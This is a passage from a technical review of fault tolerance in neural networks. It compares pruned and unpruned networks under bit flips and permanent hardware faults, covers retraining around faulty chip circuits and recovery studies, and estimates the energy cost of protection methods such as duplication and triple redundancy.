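| Weights left after pruning | 16% | 85% | 83% |
| Operations left after pruning | 49% | 91% | 97% |
| Accuracy before and after pruning | 73.2%, 72.4% | 92.9%, 92.0% | 73.2%, 72.4% |
| Speed gain over the hardened, unpruned network | 24% | 1% | 4.7% |

The study's headline figure, that hardened pruned networks run up to 24% faster than hardened unpruned ones, comes from AlexNet alone. The hardened, pruned AlexNet also took 6% less time than the unprotected original. Pruning removed too little from the VGG networks to make much difference to their speed.

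The hardened networks also kept more accuracy under bit flips if they had been pruned first. Some of this advantage comes from having fewer flips. Ahmadilivani and colleagues used a fixed error rate per bit, so the pruned AlexNet had only about a sixth as many flips as the unpruned one. Their results don't show whether the pruned network would also do better with the same number of flips.

Choosing carefully which channels to prune doesn't always preserve spare capacity. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) describes a method for pruning language models that never removes the most critical channels and, among certain others, tends to remove the most redundant first. This should preserve accuracy, but it may remove the channels that could stand in for a damaged one. An engineer who expects faults might prefer to keep some of these redundant channels.

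### Retraining after damage

A permanent fault leaves time for a different approach, which is to retrain the network around it. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults*, simulated a chip with a grid of 65,536 multiplying circuits, modelled on Google's Tensor Processing Unit. Four faulty circuits were enough to lower a speech recogniser's accuracy from 74.1% to 39.7%, because they added large errors to the sums. The repair has four steps:

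1. Test the chip to find the faulty circuits.
2. Switch on a bypass around each one, so that it adds nothing to the sum.
3. Set every weight assigned to a bypassed circuit to zero.
4. Retrain the other weights, resetting the lost ones to zero after every update.

The bypass is necessary because a broken multiplier can produce a wrong result even when its weight is zero. The bypass adds about 9% to the area of the grid. The lost weights must stay at zero during retraining, or the network would learn to use connections the chip can't provide.

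With a quarter of the circuits bypassed, a digit reader and the speech recogniser lost almost no accuracy, even without retraining. With half bypassed, they needed retraining to get close to their original accuracy, and AlexNet still lost 8 points after retraining. Retraining AlexNet took an hour, but when a quarter of the circuits were faulty, 12 minutes gave nearly the same result. However, each chip has its own pattern of faults, so the network must be retrained for each one, and *Reduce* (2023) criticises the overhead of doing this for many chips.

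Retraining works only if the surviving inputs contain information about the lost one. For a single unit whose inputs average zero, the best adjustment reduces the error from a lost weight to

(1 − r²) × the error before retraining,

where r is the correlation between the lost input and the mixture of surviving inputs that predicts it best. In the earlier two-weight example, r² is ½, so retraining halves the error from 2 to 1. If r is 0, retraining this unit can't help. A pruned unit has fewer inputs to draw on, so r may be lower, although other units can also adjust. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (2024) likewise warns that pruning and retraining around faults often reduces capacity, especially in small networks where every weight matters.

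Large networks can recover quickly from damage when retrained. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), VGG-19 lost a quarter of the filters in one layer and returned to within one percentage point of its original accuracy after a single pass through the training data. An answer counted as correct if it was among the network's five best guesses.

Recovery is harder if nobody knows where the faults are and some of the faulty weights are stuck at high values. In *STAR*, Khan, Han and Sengupta (2026) simulated chips that store weights as electrical conductances, with half the faulty cells stuck at zero and half at twice the normal maximum. With 9% of the cells faulty, plain retraining restored an image classifier's accuracy to an average of only 33.1% (standard deviation 28 points), compared with 87.4% originally. Their method records each unit's average output for every class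 before the damage, then pushes the damaged network towards those averages as it retrains. This raised accuracy to 75.9% (standard deviation 1.3 points). They used a learning rule designed for such chips, so ordinary training might not fail as often.

### Recovery in full and pruned networks

Moore, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration*, compared recovery in a full and a pruned network directly. Like Lusch and colleagues, they wanted to imitate brain disease and worried that an ordinary network has too much spare capacity. They removed whole filters from a version of VGG-19 that sorts small photographs into ten classes, keeping 8.54% of its weights. They then damaged both networks in up to 15 rounds. Each round deleted a random 20% of the remaining weights and retrained the others for three passes, with the deleted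 weights held at zero. The results are averages of ten runs:

| | Full network | Pruned network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before damage | 20.0 million | 1.7 million |
| Accuracy before damage | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Similar accuracy after retraining | 87.4% after losing 83.2% of weights | 87.0% after losing 67.2% |
| Similar number of weights left (0.7 million) | 77.6% after losing 96.5% | 88.1% after losing 59.0% |

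The full network could lose a larger share of its weights than the pruned one and still recover, reaching 92.4% even after losing 20%. The difference is even greater for equal numbers of faults, because a million weights are 59% of the pruned network but only 5% of the full one.

With equal numbers of weights left, the pruned network scored more than 10 points higher. Pruning had removed its filters according to their size, while most of the full network's losses were random. The full network had also been through 15 rounds of damage by then, compared with four for the pruned one. Moore and colleagues call the two networks' ability to recover "remarkably similar". That is fair for moderate damage, but once the pruned network had lost 83% or more of its weights, its accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs.

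Without retraining, both networks fell to about 10% accuracy, the same as guessing, after losing the first 20% of their weights. The ability to recover through retraining is therefore little use to a device that can't stop to retrain or has no training data.

### What protection costs

Most of these studies measured time, memory or chip area instead of energy, so the costs in this table are only a rough guide to energy use:

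| Method | Damage it addresses | Cost before use or during repair | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Random loss of units | Little | None |
| Targeted dropout | Removal of the smallest weights | Little | None |
| Fault-aware training | The faults simulated in training | Little for a new network, retraining for an existing one | None |
| Repair from a pattern | Bit flips in stored weights | Special training | Extra arithmetic for every unit |
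| Range checks and 15% duplication | Bit flips in stored weights | Measuring ranges and vulnerability | Roughly 10% to 20% more time |
| Retraining around faults | Permanent faults | Testing and retraining each chip | Little, apart from a bypass circuit |

Energy saved by pruning can pay for protection that costs something on every run. Suppose that pruning reduces energy use to a fraction e of the original, and that duplicating channels and checking their outputs add fractions d and c of the pruned network's energy. The protected network costs no more than the original if

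e × (1 + d + c) ≤ 1.

With 15% duplication and 10% for the checks, pruning must save at least 20% of the energy (e ≤ 0.8). The next table applies this to Ahmadilivani and colleagues' networks, assuming either that all the energy goes into arithmetic or that it all goes into fetching weights, which the checks barely affect.

| | Energy if arithmetic dominates | Energy if fetching weights dominates |
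|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61% | 19% |
| VGG-11 | 113% | 97% |
| VGG-16 | 121% | 96% |

AlexNet stays well within its original budget either way. The VGG networks stay within theirs only if fetching weights uses most of the energy.

Heavier pruning could pay for much more protection. Moore and colleagues' pruned network needs about a third of the original operations, so three complete copies would use about as much arithmetic as the original and only 26% of the memory. If faults spoil each copy's answer independently with probability q, at least two of the three fail with probability

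3q² − 2q³.

If each of three copies of a network independently has a 1% chance of a large error, their median output has at most about a 0.03% chance of one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that this probability falls exponentially as copies are added, as long as each copy has less than a one-in-three chance of a large error. The copies would need separate memory and circuits, because a shared fault could corrupt several of them at once.
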